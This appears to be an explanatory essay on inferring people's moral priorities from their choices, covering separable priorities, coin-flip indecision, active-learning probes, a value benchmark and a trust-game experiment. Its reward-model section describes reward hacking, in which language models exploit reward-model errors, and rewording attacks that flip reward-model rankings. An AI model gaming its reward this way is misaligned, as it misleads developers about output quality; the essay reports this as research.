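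With this approach, an assistant could work out what to do in the volunteer's case without knowing why the volunteer acted as they did. If the volunteer says that knowing someone should make no difference, the assistant can count both people's needs equally, whether the cause was partiality or inattention. The correction shows which reasons the volunteer endorses, which may not be the ones behind the original choices.

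The normative assumption is that people's stated standards take priority over their choices. A volunteer might disown partiality because it sounds bad but still value friends more. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. But the assumption is easier to examine than one hidden in a formula for noise, because the person can read the standard and object to it. It works best where people agree, and participants were divided on whether dependents, mental health or a criminal record should affect who gets a kidney. The same weight on one of those features would therefore count as a bias for some participants and a reason for others.

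## Priorities about the overall pattern that single comparisons cannot show

Every model so far evaluates one case at a time, but people also care about the pattern across many decisions. Someone may not mind which of two patients waits for an operation today, yet object if patients from the same part of town always have to wait. Flanigan and Si point out that voting researchers know a similar problem. A voter who wants both doctors and patients on a committee can't express this by voting on each candidate separately.

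Flanigan and Si build a choice model around such concerns. They follow the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who described people as reasoning from several core values rather than a single ranking. In their model, a person judges whole policies, which Flanigan and Si call decision rules. A policy specifies what to do in every possible case. A priority is one way of ranking all the policies, such as by how many lives they save, and a person can have several priorities with different weights.

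### Separable and inseparable priorities

Let u(F) be how well a policy F does by one priority. To find out what that priority implies for a single case, keep everything F does in the other cases and change only its choice in this one:

gap = u(F with option A in this case) − u(F with option B in this case).

A positive gap favors A. The rest of the policy, which stays fixed, is the background.

A priority is perfectly separable if the gap is the same for every background. Saving as many people as possible is perfectly separable, because rescuing five people instead of two saves three more however other cases are decided. A priority is inseparable if the gap is positive for some backgrounds and negative for others, so the better choice by that priority in one case depends on how other cases are decided. Flanigan and Si give three examples of inseparable priorities: proportionality, which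 requires that each group get its share of the benefits or harms; egalitarianism, which requires that nobody end up with too little overall; and equal treatment, which requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in something like a patient's ethnicity.

A survey question about one case doesn't mention a background. So in the model, the person reduces the gaps for all possible backgrounds to one number for each priority, such as their average, and then weighs the priorities against each other.

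If every priority is perfectly separable, this step is trivial and each option has its own score. Flanigan and Si prove that their model then becomes the standard random-utility model, in which a person compares two scores with some random noise. The Bradley–Terry formula is one version of this model. Any random-utility model of this kind also translates back into separable priorities, and the best policy is the same either way. This requires the person to always lean toward one option, however slightly, so that indecision is only noise.

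### Four delayed operations

On four occasions, a hospital has to postpone one of two operations. Each time, one patient lives in the city's northern district and the other in its southern district, which has the same population. The patients are otherwise alike. Anna wants the delays to fall equally on both districts, and judges a policy by how far the north's share of the delays is from one half. Ben thinks a coin toss should settle each case.

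A researcher asks Anna about the first case alone. Her answer depends on the other three delays, which could fall in eight ways.

| Other delays that fall on the north | Number of ways | Distance from half if the north patient waits | Distance from half if the south patient waits | Who should wait, for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | North patient |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | North patient |
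| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | South patient |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | South patient |

Four of the eight backgrounds favor each answer, always by 0.25, so Anna has no reason to prefer either. If she has to choose, she picks at random, as Ben does. The same is true of the other three cases, and a model fitted to either person's answers will find no preference at all. (Flanigan and Si's own formula squares the distance from the target. The gaps then vary in size here, but they still cancel.)

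Yet Anna and Ben want different things from the hospital. Anna is fully satisfied with only six of the 16 possible policies, those that split the delays two and two. Ben's coin produces an even split 37.5% of the time and puts all four delays on one district 12.5% of the time. A hospital that relied on the fitted model could make the north patient wait every time in the mistaken belief that Anna didn't mind.

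### What unlimited answers leave open

Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if half of the backgrounds favor one option and the other half favor the other option by exactly the same amount, as in Anna's case. They prove that adding such a priority to a person's other priorities changes forced answers about single cases only by making the person look less consistent. The priority's weight could be anything from zero to just below one. Asking every possible question any number of times would not narrow this range, even if the researcher knew that the person might have such a priority.

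Suppose Anna lives in the north and gives a weight of 0.1 to sparing her own district and 0.9 to splitting the waits evenly between north and south. In a single case, either choice is equally uneven, so the concern for an even split cancels out and her answers lean toward making the south patient wait. Someone who cared only about sparing the north but answered less consistently would give the same answers. A researcher who uses the standard model will recommend that the south patient wait every time. If each priority scores policies from 0 to 1, an even split is worth 0.95 to Anna, the recommended policy 0.10, and the worst policy 0. Flanigan and Si give a similar example with two cases and a family member.

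Priorities that don't cancel exactly do affect the answers, but the standard model misrepresents them. Suppose 55% of the population lives in the north and Anna, who now cares only about proportion, wants the north to have 55% of the delays. If she averages over backgrounds, she leans slightly toward making the north patient wait in each of the four cases. The standard model fits her answers perfectly with a weight on living in the north, so the researcher sees no sign of a mistake. Under this model, the north patient should always wait. That policy misses Anna's target by 45 percentage points, while an even split misses it by 5 and the worst policy by 55.

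When a person has several priorities at once, sometimes no set of separate scores can reproduce their answers. The answers then look inconsistent, and Flanigan and Si suggest this may be one source of the inconsistency researchers observe in real surveys.

The proof that these priorities do not show in people's answers assumes that, when a case leaves out the background, people treat all possible backgrounds alike, however far-fetched, and combine them within each priority before comparing priorities. People can't literally do this, because twenty cases with two options each already allow more than a million policies. Anna would more likely imagine the hospital as it is now. If she believes that the north has had most of the delays so far, her concern for proportion will lead her to make the south patient wait each time, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that she favors the north.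 She might also remember her earlier answers and alternate between districts. This would show in the order of her answers, which the usual fitting methods ignore.

### Indifference and conflict

The proof also assumes that people must pick one of the two options. Flanigan and Si's second concern is that forced choices hide the difference between indifference and conflict. In their model, a person adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. If the total is below a threshold τ₁, the person is indifferent. If the total reaches τ₁ but the two sides differ by less than a fraction τ₂ of it, the person is in conflict.

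Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. In one pair, the evidence is 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B. The total of 0.03 is below the threshold, so the person is indifferent. In another pair, the evidence is 0.45 for A and 0.44 for B. The total is 0.89, and the difference of 0.01 is well below a quarter of that, so the person is torn. The standard model uses only the difference, which is 0.01 in both pairs, so it predicts the same nearly even odds for both. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a runaway trolley that must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and being torn with one that must hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

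Letting people report these states might distinguish Anna from Ben, depending on how she handles the backgrounds. If she averages them, the evidence cancels out and she is as indifferent as Ben. If she goes by the strongest argument for each side, she has equally strong reasons both ways and will say she is torn.

Some evidence suggests that people feel this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si reread 20 interviews that Keswani and colleagues conducted about kidney allocation, each of which included three choices between patients. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews. In eight interviews, they found them in at least two of the three choices. They counted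 hedges such as "probably" and "I guess," which people also use when they have made up their minds, so the count of 18 may be too high.

### When people may flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They asked two groups of about 60 people the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group had to name a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose to flip a coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

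Discarding the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, does not give the same result as the group that had to choose. Both methods would do so if people flipped only when two patients seemed equally good. The less popular patient got 17% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient got 11% when the flips were discarded and 23% when they were counted as half votes. Both differences from 17% are statistically significant, although the test seems to treat each person's 15 answers as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

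The tenth question shows how misleading a forced majority can be. Among people who had to choose, 54 picked one patient and 6 picked the other. In the group that could also flip a coin, 35 people preferred to flip, 22 picked the first patient and 5 picked the second. McElfresh and colleagues also report on patients who differ only in whether they have three or four drinks a week. People who must choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A choice model fitted to the forced answers would give drinking a large weight, even though most of these people apparently didn't think one drink was a good enough reason to decide who gets the kidney.

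(Researchers who use language models to simulate respondents could miss this. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that the models of that time rarely expressed indecision in such cases, even when they could choose a coin flip.)

A coin flip is harder to interpret, because people may find the patients too similar or not want to play God. For a second study, McElfresh and colleagues expressed five possible explanations as formulas and fitted them to the answers of 106 people who had flipped at least once. Each person had answered 40 questions, half used for fitting and half for testing. The formula for flipping when the patients are nearly equal in value was the best of all the models for 29 people, and the one for flipping when both patients seem deserving was best for 22. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, was best for 30. The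 formula for conflict, in which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature, was never the best.

This is weak evidence against Flanigan and Si, who define conflict differently. The evidence for their version, which they describe as a hybrid of the two formulas that did best, is also weak. Those formulas had median log losses of 0.83 and 0.85 on the test answers, and 20 test answers per person are too few to separate models that close. Coin flips are also choice data, and several explanations fit them about equally well.

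### Simulated people who are torn

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced answers distort what a researcher learns. They created 40 artificial people with known weights on five features. A learning program chose informative questions for each person and interpreted the answers with the standard logistic model. Whenever a simulated person was indifferent or torn, that person used one of three rules to pick an answer.

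| Habit when indifferent or torn | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favors either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses measure how much worse the learned policy's choices were, judged by the simulated person's own weights, as a share of the difference between the best and worst options. On average, the learned policy chose almost as well as the true weights would have. But the learned weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, and in predictable directions. For simulated people who fell back on their most important priority, the program gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. For those who picked candidates like themselves, it shifted weight toward their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

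In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were indifferent or torn, and the program was designed to use those reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the five weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and did so exactly as the logistic model assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded every indecisive answer. Telling indifference apart from conflict hardly affected the speed of learning.

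A report of being torn limits the weights from both sides. Suppose A is better on one feature and B is better by the same amount on another. Choosing A suggests only that the first feature has more weight. With τ₂ at 0.25, being torn suggests that neither weight is more than about 1.7 times the other.

The gain would probably be smaller with real people. The simulated people report indifference without error, which gives the program unusually clean information. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might claim indecision to save effort, and that the reports may help less when a program doesn't choose the questions. When the simulated people were indecisive about most pairs, the ideal forced answers did better. All the simulated priorities were also separable, so the results don't show that reports of indecision would reveal a concern like Anna's.

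### Asking for the priorities

Flanigan and Si propose a remedy called priority-aware learning. The researcher first asks people to describe in their own words how a policy should and shouldn't behave, and turns each priority into a formula that scores policies. People then compare options as usual. Because the researcher can calculate what each priority implies for each question, every answer narrows the range of possible weights on the priorities. The researcher also asks for the reasons behind the answers, adds any new priorities to the list, and reinterprets the earlier answers.

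This would help with the 55% target. A researcher who knew Anna wanted proportional delays would understand why she leaned toward making the north patient wait, and would recommend an even split. Flanigan and Si describe the procedure but don't test it on people, and they assume the answers can identify all the weights.

In this example they can't. Suppose Anna's list also included the view that northerners should wait. Both priorities would push each of her four answers in the same direction, by the same amount every time, so no number of answers could show how to divide the weight between them. The researcher's conclusion would depend entirely on what she had said. If she mentioned proportionality only because it sounds fair, her choices would not expose this. (How far people's accounts of their own reasons can be trusted is a large question in itself.)

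Turning words into formulas is also difficult. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that more lives are always better, or that any policy that ever saves the smaller group is unacceptable. Flanigan and Si note that people may not know which version they hold. They suggest that the researcher keep several formulas and ask more questions when the difference would affect a decision. They also argue that a rough list of someone's real priorities is better than an exact model that cannot express them. That seems right for priorities like Anna's, which the standard model will miss or misread no matter how many answers it is given.

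Researchers could instead ask people to compare whole policies, but nobody can take in a policy that covers a million cases. A summary is easier to judge. It might say, for example, that one policy puts 60% of delays on the north and another puts 50% there. But whoever writes the summary decides which patterns people will notice. Someone who would have objected to a difference between rich and poor patients won't see it in a table of delays by district.

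It is easier to ask about one case and supply the missing background: "The last three delays all fell on the north. Who should wait this time?" Anna would pick the south patient, and Ben would still toss a coin. But a researcher would think to ask this only after suspecting that someone might care how the delays fall across districts.

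## Test cases on which the rival models disagree

The question about the last three delays works because Anna and Ben should answer it differently, even though their answers to ordinary questions look alike. Researchers can search for such questions systematically by computing each rival model's predictions for many possible cases. They then ask the person about a case where the predictions differ. Such a case is called an out-of-distribution probe if it lies outside the pattern of the original survey.

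A single test case can distinguish models that agree on hundreds of ordinary pairs. For example, the lexicographic rule and the weighted sum made the same predictions throughout the survey, but they disagree about the childless patient who would gain five decades of life.

### How the search works

The search starts from a Rashomon set. If the models are weighted sums, the set is roughly an ellipsoid, and a researcher can draw weights from it at random or take the two ends of its longest axis. For small decision trees, Xin and colleagues found a way to explore the whole set. For neural networks, researchers usually train the same network many times from random starting points and keep the versions that fit well.

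The researcher then gives each model a probability of being right, often the same for all, and repeats four steps:

1. Compute every model's prediction for each pair in a large pool of possible questions.
2. Ask the pair whose answer should reveal the most about which model is right.
3. Multiply each model's probability by the probability it gave to the person's answer, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
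4. Drop any model whose probability has become negligible.

The third step is to update each model's probability with Bayes' rule. People are not perfectly consistent, so a single surprising answer makes a model less probable without ruling it out.

To choose the pair, researchers use a quantity called expected information gain:

information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

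where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The entropy of the average prediction measures the researcher's uncertainty about the answer. The average entropy of the separate predictions measures the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew which model was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right, which is the part an answer can help remove. Identifying the right one of two equally likely models with certainty requires 1 bit of information.

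Suppose one model gives option A a probability of 0.95 and an equally likely rival gives it 0.05. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits, so the answer provides, on average, 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits of information about which model is right. If the person picks A, the probability of the first model rises from 50% to 95%.

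Now suppose the two predictions are 0.90 and 0.88. Their average is 0.89, which has an entropy of 0.4999 bits. The separate entropies are 0.4690 and 0.5294 bits, which average 0.4992. The question yields the difference, about 0.0007 bits, which is a thousandth as much as before. If the person picks A, the probability of the first model rises only to 50.6%.

When both models assign a probability of 0.5 to each option in a pair, a person's answer is hard to predict but doesn't favor either model. Asking people about the cases they find hardest is therefore a poor way to tell models apart.

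Choosing pairs on which the models disagree can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to distinguish Models 1 and 2, the kidney models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in opposite orders. If the weights apply to standardized differences and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, a random pair yields about 0.003 bits of information on average, and it would take roughly 380 such pairs to favor the correct model by 19 to 1. A pair yields 0.22 bits if one patient is younger by two standard deviations and the other has more years to gain, also by two standard deviations. Model 1 gives the older patient a 0.77 probability of being chosen, while Model 2 gives 0.23. About five pairs like this would produce the same odds. Because the correlation is so high, they would almost never appear in a hospital's records, so the researcher has to invent them.

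### Trying it on simulated people

Active learning methods use earlier answers to choose the next question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) asked whether active learning suits moral preferences, which may be less settled than preferences about what to buy. They simulated people with known weights on 3 to 15 features and had each one choose between options in up to 50 pairs.

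The researchers compared random questions with two active methods. The Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. The boundary method fits a single model and picks the pair whose options are closest in value under that model. When the simulated people used fixed weights, both methods led to better predictions of new choices than random questions did. The researchers then tested what happened when the assumptions behind active learning did not hold.

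| What the simulated people did | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed their weights partway, with five features | The Bayesian method often recovered and moved ahead |
| Changed their weights after 20 or 30 answers, with ten features | Both methods were often no better, and sometimes worse |
| Made random errors, mostly between close options | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise |
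| Drew slightly different weights for each question | Almost no advantage |
| Used if-then rules while the researcher fitted weighted sums | A marginal gain for the Bayesian method with many features, none with few |
| Used features that the researcher had not recorded | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |

Active learning fails in these cases because it chooses new questions using a model fitted to earlier answers. If someone changes their mind after 30 answers, those answers keep steering the method toward questions about the old weights. If someone uses a threshold but the researcher has allowed only weighted sums, the method will choose questions that distinguish between weighted sums, although none of them is right. Keswani and colleagues also cite a finding by Lowell and co-workers that data collected in this way are tied to the model that selected them. The questions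 may therefore be badly suited to testing a different kind of decision rule later.

These simulations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Real people seem to have some of the same problems. In the kidney data that Boerstler and colleagues collected over ten days, many participants' weights changed considerably from one session to the next. On some repeated pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. Inconsistency limits how much even a well-designed question can reveal. If two models disagree completely about a pair but the person slips 15% of the time, the models' predicted probabilities of one answer are 0.85 and 0.15, and the question yields 0.39 bits, a little over half as much as in the earlier example.

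Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to early answers and searching over a broader class of models, such as one that includes both weighted sums and decision trees. Including some random pairs also seems wise, because they are useful even if all the models are wrong.

### A value and a surface feature that always go together

Researchers can also use probes to find out what an AI system has inferred about a person. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built a test that begins with perfectly ambiguous evidence. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user made between two AI tools. The chosen tool always has the same moral value and the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language.

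The test question swaps the features, so the user must choose between a tool that avoids harm but is informal and one that promotes justice but is formal. The model predicts the user's choice. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

Six of the values are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and repairing past wrongs, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. GPT-4o proposed the superficial features, which are contrasts such as formal versus casual forms of address. Human raters then judged how shallow, neutral and widely applicable each one was, and the researchers kept 20. They set the choices in eight areas of life, including health care and law.

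The researchers checked these materials in three human studies. In the first, raters who took a clear position distinguished deep values from shallow preferences about 90% of the time for the features that made the final list. In the second, participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third, participants learned which combinations of value and feature were available and matched them to the right descriptions in 98% of 210 trials. These results suggest that the texts express what the researchers intended. But none of the studies asked people to do the models' task of predicting a choice from the ambiguous examples, so there is no human score for comparison.

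Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value in 30% of their predictions on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The number of examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied more between values and was 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

In a follow-up, Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to go by the underlying value. This raised the average only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step without that instruction lowered it to 25%, possibly because the written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features.

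### Whether following the surface feature is a mistake

"This user wants to avoid harm" and "this user likes formal language" both predict every choice in the examples. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them should not change, whether the user has made five choices or 40. Only background expectations can favor one over the other, and they might well favor formal language, since plenty of people choose software for its manner and probably few choose it for its commitment to repairing past wrongs. The user might also care about both, and the examples don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

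Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the rates themselves. A low score shows which way a model leans when the evidence is tied, but not necessarily that the model is wrong. That is still worth knowing about a system that will act on people's behalf.

The result with the explicit instruction is better evidence of a failure, because the instruction specified which kind of reason to follow and the models still followed the superficial feature about two times in three. The models did well when the researchers gave them the tasks from the human studies, which name the values, so they may have had trouble inferring from a series of choices which value the user was pursuing.

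Calling a feature superficial also requires a judgment that choice data can't provide. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a procedure for removing misleading features from models of quality, in which a language model makes the final decision about which features are misleading. The paper warns that removing such a feature can also remove real quality, since a longer story may also be better. Formal language could likewise be part of real quality if the user takes it as a sign of respect.

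An assistant with a real user could ask which of the two mattered, but the benchmark allowed only A or B as an answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether newer models can tell when a question is necessary. In tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing an apartment, a model should act if one option is acceptable whatever the missing preference is, propose a change to the requirements if no option can meet them, and otherwise ask. GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 93% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should have acted, so it rarely missed a case that called for a question or a change. These tasks don't involve moral choices, and they state most preferences outright, so they don't test whether a model can recognize a value behind a series of examples.

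The nine models in the Deep Value Benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30% figure is not a reliable description of current systems. They also learned about the user only from examples in the prompt. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead trained open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, then measured how the models' behavior shifted on 66 values. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Similarity in the models' internal activity as they applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The name of a value is evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from examples of it. The experiment does not establish whether superficial features of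 the examples were responsible.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Reward models, which developers use to train AI systems on human preferences, are an older example of models that perform equally well on familiar cases but differ on new ones. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 models differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the sample of data it sees. They combined five seeds for pretraining, in which a network learns from general web text, with five for fine-tuning, in which it learns the task.

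On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

The researchers then had a reward model choose the best of several candidate outputs, and reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen outputs much lower than it did. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidates, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, although they had been just as accurate on the familiar data. The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores from one of the reward models.

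Training a language model against a reward model unintentionally turns up cases on which rival reward models disagree. It pushes the language model toward the outputs that its reward model scores highest, including some that score well only because of the reward model's errors. Exploiting these errors is called reward hacking. The outputs soon stop resembling any that people compared to provide the reward model's training data.

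Eisenstein and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by averaging the scores of five reward models, called an ensemble. They picked the highest-scoring summary from a set of candidates, then used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary output. The picked summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model did the scoring, 87.3% with an ensemble whose models shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose models had different pretraining seeds.

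But averaging can't correct an error that every member of an ensemble makes. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons all erred in the same direction on answers very different from those in the comparisons. After training for helpfulness, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. Agreement across a Rashomon set of moral choice models could be misleading for the same reason, especially if one researcher chose the features and the survey for all of them.

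More recent work on this instability needs some care in interpretation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. That example proves less than it seems to. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given question changes no prediction. (Eisenstein and colleagues adjusted their training to remove this freedom.)

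Banerjee and colleagues propose to keep a language model closer to its original behavior where the reward models' scores vary a lot. In a toy problem with three options, this reduced the chance of doing worse than the starting point from 39% to 0.15%. Their proof assumes that errors in the scores are independent and average to zero. If all the reward models scored lists too highly, that assumption would be false, and the method would miss the error because the scores would not vary much.

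*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for such test cases directly. The researchers reword two responses a few words at a time, keeping the meaning the same, until the reward model reverses its ranking of them. They can also reverse the ranking by adding a warning to the better response and a sentence to the worse one that calls it helpful and safe. Because they keep searching until they find a reversal, the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are. The reversals are still informative, because a reward model that ranked responses purely by meaning would not change its ranking when only the wording changed.

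Once researchers have identified a superficial feature, they can try to train a model to ignore it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this by treating two responses as tied when they differ only in superficial features. In its simulations, the researchers knew which features were superficial because they had created the data, but with real responses, someone has to decide whether length or formality is superficial.

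### Strange cases and missing models

Searching for the cases where the models disagree most tends to produce strange questions. Models 1 and 2 disagree more strongly when the age gap between the patients is larger and the older one would gain more extra years than the younger. An unconstrained search would therefore pick a toddler who would gain a week and a 95-year-old who would gain decades. A person asked to choose between them might suspect a trick, or fall back on a rule they would never apply to ordinary patients. Their answer would then be little evidence of how they choose between a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old.

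Milder test cases avoid some of this but require more answers. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 takes about 17 questions if the gaps between the patients are one standard deviation, compared with about five if they are two. The extra questions seem worth asking. A researcher can also start with ordinary pairs and widen the gaps gradually. If the person's choices change sharply at the point where the patients become hard to believe, and none of the models predicts a change there, the strangeness is probably responsible. Experiments that vary a single motive within an ordinary situation can also avoid the problem.

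Even believable probes are hard dilemmas, because they set the considerations against each other. Boerstler and colleagues' data suggest that people answer less consistently when a pair feels difficult, so a probe will often reveal less than the formula predicts. Keswani and colleagues also review evidence that people form their preferences in unfamiliar situations as they go along. Someone who has never thought about whether the young deserve priority may develop a view after 20 questions about it, and the search would then detect a value that its own questions had helped to create.

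Bayes' rule also ranks a model as most probable even when the right model is not in the set, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose someone thinks children should come before adults but otherwise considers only years gained. If the set contains only weighted sums of youth and years gained, and many of the probes involve children, the search may end with high confidence in a large weight on youth. A hospital that used this weight would favor a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old even when both would gain the same number of years, which the person never wanted.

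If every model in the set assigned low probability to a run of answers, the set may be missing a model. Testing the winning model on random pairs can also expose the problem, since a model that predicts them badly is probably the wrong kind. But neither check can reveal an error in a type of case that nobody has asked about.

Some rival models agree on every available test case, so searching for a disagreement cannot separate them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found an example using a simulated taxi in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 neural networks to imitate an expert that could complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then checked every situation each network could reach during the task. Eighty-two networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs, but many of these differed in how much importance they gave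 to features such as fuel and location.

No test within the five-job task could have separated these networks. Gross and colleagues then gave a longer, seven-job task to five of them, all with different rankings of the features. One network always finished, one finished 94% of the time, one finished 18% of the time, and two never finished. The differences in ranking may not have caused the differences in performance, since the researchers didn't test whether networks with the same ranking also performed differently. But the experiment shows that models can tie perfectly because the task is narrow. A wider range of cases would not separate accounts that predict the same choice in every possible situation, such as the opposite accounts of the nurse who relieves pain.

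## Experiments that pull motives apart

Researchers can often separate two motives in an ordinary situation. They change one thing that should matter to only one of them and see whether the person's behavior changes.

Suppose a man always tips the waiter five euros. He may want to reward the waiter, or he may not want to look mean in front of his friends. If he can leave the tip where nobody sees it, he no longer has to worry about looking mean, but the waiter still gets whatever he leaves. If he again leaves five euros, he probably wasn't tipping to avoid looking mean. If he leaves three, he seems to have had both motives, and the worry about looking mean added about two euros to the tip.

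An intervention like this compares two situations instead of relying on one informative case. Influences that are the same in both, such as the man's income, can't explain a difference between the choices. The researcher doesn't have to know the exact weight of either motive, only the direction in which each should move the choice. But a change that affects only one motive is hard to find.

### A trust game with a hidden multiplier

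In a trust game, an investor gets ten tokens and can send any number of them to another player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the tokens sent, for example by four, and the trustee decides how many to give back. Trustees commonly return about half. Some may dislike ending up with more than the investor, which economists call inequity aversion. Others may dislike letting down an investor who expected half back, which economists call guilt aversion. Returning half fits both motives, so researchers can't tell from the ordinary game which one a trustee has.

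In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019) used a Hidden Multiplier Trust Game, in which the investor always believes that the multiplier is four. Only the trustee knows the real multiplier, which is four in half of the rounds, two in a quarter and six in a quarter. The real multiplier changes what an equal split would be, but not what the investor expects.

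If the investor sends all ten tokens, the motives predict these returns:

| Real multiplier | Tokens the trustee has | Inequity-averse | Guilt-averse | Opportunist | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The opportunist always follows one of the two moral rules, but picks the cheaper one each time. To cover all four kinds of trustee with one formula, van Baar and colleagues assume that a trustee chooses the return S that maximizes

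U = Θ × kept − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ).

"Kept" is the share of the multiplied tokens that the trustee keeps, and Θ measures greed. The trustee assumes that an investor who sends I tokens expects 2I back, so guilt is ((2I − S)/4I)². Inequity is the squared difference between one half and the trustee's share of all the tokens, including any that the investor didn't send.

Because of the "min," only the smaller of the two penalties counts. When Φ is zero, a trustee with 60 tokens can avoid any penalty by returning either 20 or 30, so the trustee returns 20. A negative Φ pushes the trustee toward consistent guilt aversion and a positive one toward consistent inequity aversion.

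Fifty-seven students in Nijmegen played 80 rounds as trustees in a brain scanner. The researchers fitted Θ and Φ to each student's returns and grouped the students by comparing these values with those of simulated trustees. Twenty-four students were inequity-averse, 21 were opportunists, seven were greedy and five were guilt-averse. The fitted model accounted for 86% of the variation in held-out returns on average.

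The combined model also did better than models with fewer motives. Its AIC, which penalizes extra parameters, was on average 229 points lower than that of a model with greed alone and 82 points lower than that of a model with greed and guilt. It was only 11 points lower than that of a model with greed and inequity aversion, but the difference was still statistically significant. In a replication with 102 people, without the scanner, the differences were 220, 76 and 13 points. The exact group sizes are less certain than the general pattern, because many students' values lay close to the boundary between two groups.

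### What the opportunists want

Van Baar and colleagues describe the opportunists as switching between two moral rules to keep as much money as they can justify. But a trustee with two steady motives would return the same amounts without looking for an excuse to keep more. This trustee hates to disappoint the investor but refuses to end up poorer than the investor. With 60 tokens, the trustee returns the 20 the investor expects and keeps 40. With 20 tokens, returning 20 would leave the trustee with nothing, so the trustee returns 10 and keeps 10.

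Limiting the trustee's choices might also separate the two accounts. Suppose a trustee with 20 tokens can return either all of them or none. Under van Baar and colleagues' formula, an opportunist who isn't too greedy would return all 20, because that satisfies one of the rules. Someone who refuses to end up behind would return none.

The difference matters outside the laboratory. If opportunists are looking for a justification, they will use any new excuse that saves them money, but most excuses won't affect them if they simply want to avoid falling behind.

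### Different brain activity behind the same return

The researchers used brain scans to look for differences between people who made the same choice. They divided the brain into 200 regions and compared every pair of students' activity patterns, recorded while the students decided how much to return in rounds with a multiplier of four. In 27 regions, students with more similar values of Θ and Φ also had more similar patterns.

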